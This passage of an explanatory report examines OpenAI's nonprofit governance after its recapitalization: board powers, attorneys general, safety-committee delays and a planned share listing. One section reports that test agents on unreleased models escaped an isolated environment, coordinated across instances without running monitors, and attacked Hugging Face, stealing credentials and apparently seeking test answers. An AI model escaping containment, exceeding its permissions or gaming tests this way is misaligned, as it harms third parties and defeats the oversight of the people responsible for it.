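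The nonprofit decides whether to release a model, so the attorneys general can hold its directors to their duty and could sue them if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. However, the memorandum does not entitle California to advance notice of a release.

The attorneys general can also use the laws that apply to any business. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the challenged practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorneys general can therefore act against the business more directly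 than Not For Private Gain suggested in May 2025, but such a suit concerns harm to the public and misleading statements, and does not require the PBC to rank its mission above profit.

Many decisions will fall between the two cases, and the published rules do not settle which side they fall on. The certificate leaves "safety and security" undefined, according to Aguilar and Bracy. Not For Private Gain wrote that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the committee's contract with the PBC or the 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority. Lobbying against a safety law could affect safety a great deal, but the terms don't explicitly cover it. A chatbot that harms its users' mental health is another hard case. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said its charitable mission required safe deployment, so they would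 probably read "safety" broadly.

### Nominal or substantial control

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, judged in May 2025 that the new plan kept "the appearance of nonprofit control while changing its substance". After seeing the October terms, he described the protections in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* as "modest but meaningful", though weaker than the nonprofit's earlier control. Not For Private Gain similarly found the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

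Zvi Mowshowitz thought control should entitle the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the PBC, before counting profits above the caps, Obsolete reported. The nonprofit could claim that share only for control it gave up, so how much it was owed depends on how one values the control it kept. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. This is an objection to the nonprofit's conduct more than to its legal powers.

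Others judged the control substantial. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that its conditions would ensure that the safety mission came first "throughout the OpenAI enterprise". In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware senator Chris Coons said a nonprofit "remains in control of OpenAI". Both were praising an agreement that Delaware had just negotiated. Aguilar and Bracy's assessment is stronger evidence because they belong to the coalition behind the April 2025 petition and had no reason to flatter OpenAI. They warned investors that the nonprofit has "almost complete control" over who sits on the PBC's board and must put its mission before the share price.

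The nonprofit's powers may have little effect in practice, because its board and the company's board have nearly the same members. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission partly offset this problem, since the attorneys general can enforce that duty. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

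Paragraph 14 required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board. By October 2026 it had two such directors out of eleven, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*. If a simple majority decides, removing the PBC's directors would take six votes, and at least four would have to come from people who sit on the PBC's board themselves.

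## How the nonprofit has used its powers since October 2025

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen thought in May 2025 that keeping the nonprofit in control would change very little. He said OpenAI had committed itself to a status quo that had already failed. In his view, OpenAI had neglected safety since November 2023 "far more so than for-profit competitors like Microsoft and Google", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. In October 2025, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, and he compared it to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

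The board took Altman back within days of firing him in November 2023, which somewhat supports Weissman's argument, although the firing itself is the obvious counterexample. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) extends the argument to Google and Anthropic, concluding that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" even though the other two have different legal structures from OpenAI's. OpenAI says its recapitalization kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*).

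### The committee's delays

The best evidence against Weissman comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, rates OpenAI as compliant on this power.

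Kolter's sworn testimony is the kind of evidence Weissman said was missing. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The quoted testimony doesn't include dates, and the committee existed before the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have come before October 2025. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

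### Who sits on the boards

At the recapitalization, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI added the heads of two banks to both boards: David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. When OpenAI published its new structure, it described every director except Altman as independent. That is correct if "independent" means only that a director is not an employee or manager. The October 2025 agreements let the PBC's board define the term.

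The *OpenAI Report Card* makes a sharper complaint about conflicts of interest. It says that about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. The report card probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April 2025 petition, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and Economic Security Project has publicised a letter to him from that coalition. The nonprofit's consent rights do not cover supply contracts like this one, so its main protection against a bad one is its choice of directors.

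On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but not the PBC's board. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. OpenAI was required to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment met that requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum.

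The number is the minimum, but the choice of Christiano is harder to dismiss. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

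But two directors can't outvote nine. In May 2025, Axios judged a repeat of Altman's firing extremely unlikely because he had much tighter control of the board by then. There is no public sign that the nonprofit has removed a PBC director since the recapitalization. As far as Not For Private Gain could tell, the PBC has also done nothing that would have required the nonprofit to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice.

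### Who does the checking

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend on others to tell them what is happening in the company. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. In March, nearly five months after the recapitalization, the nonprofit had announced its first full-time hires, who were to make grants and run its general operations. It still had no chief executive.

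The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, but the contract governing this support is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. If PBC employees provide that help, they would be checking their own employer's work, though this would still be better than no help.

Taylor's trial testimony suggests that he sees oversight as mostly the company's job. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit doesn't need a research laboratory, but his description leaves out the committee's power over safety decisions and is uncomfortably close to the corporate foundation Weissman described.

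### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated environment, where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The agents stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face said they seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

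OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents, as Not For Private Gain recounts:

- In May, one team noticed agents from separate tests communicating but did not see why it mattered.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
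- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain argues that these were all safety and security decisions, including how closely to supervise a model whose abilities were unknown and how soon to restart after a failure. The mission-only rule applies to such decisions, and the group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it. But the rule binds the PBC's directors, and employees made the known decisions. Nobody has shown that a director chose profit over safety.

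The committee oversees model development as well as release and can require safeguards, so it could have demanded better containment in June if it had known about the problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures. Either the committee knew about them and let the tests go on, or its powers were of little use because it did not know when to use them. By September Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety approach, according to a report that Dmytro Syzov (2026) republished in Ukrainian.

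OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also paused many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next major model, until they met stricter security requirements. In November it began placing assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These changes are substantial, but it is not clear which, if any, the committee required.

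The committee allowed, or at least did not stop, the release of Astra in early September. By then, OpenAI had judged that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the framework listed no safeguards for such models. It had not published the update when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment shortly before the release.

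Anthropic and Meta had also found that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three. But no charity controls Anthropic or Meta, so the incident is weak evidence that OpenAI's structure makes it less safe than its competitors, and stronger evidence that the structure had not yet made OpenAI much safer.

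### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the attack in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. In the complaint, his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of obstructing the investigation, mostly by answering subpoenas with material that was already public. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair-competition law.

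OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The complaint's title cites only unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not charity law. Its opening paragraphs treat the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and mention neither the October 2025 agreements nor the committee, so they don't show whether Bonta thinks the nonprofit broke its promises to him. He may be preparing another case. In July, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that his office, replying to their records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they did not say what it covered.

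To show how serious the danger is, the complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. This must be awkward for the nonprofit, because the same sentence appears in the statement Christiano published when he joined its board.

### The mission's wording and the annual report

Critics also say that OpenAI has weakened its mission. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI quietly dropped safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation now states its mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

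This probably did not change the legal mission. The October 2025 agreements say that the recapitalization left the nonprofit's mission unchanged, and Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant on this point. The word was also missing from the goal in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, as quoted by Lévesque: to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* points out that OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires it to advance safety.

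The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the recapitalization. But the closures it describes span roughly two years, and the recapitalization was only one year old, so some of them seem to predate it. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team last, shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, when the first was nearly due, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Answers to those questions would do more to refute Weissman than anything OpenAI has published so far.

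### What a share sale would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Its finance chief later told employees to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. New investors would not dilute the Class N stock, no matter how many ordinary shares they bought.

New shares would dilute the nonprofit's vote when other shareholders try to remove a director. Not For Private Gain calculates that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. With one vote per share, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would then take about 86% of the other votes (66.7 ÷ 77.7), down from 90%. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

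The committee's approval right is less certain to survive a listing, because it depends on the unpublished contract. Aguilar and Bracy have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. The public could learn more about the nonprofit's control from a detailed prospectus than from what OpenAI has disclosed so far, but Aguilar and Bracy note that the commission has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.
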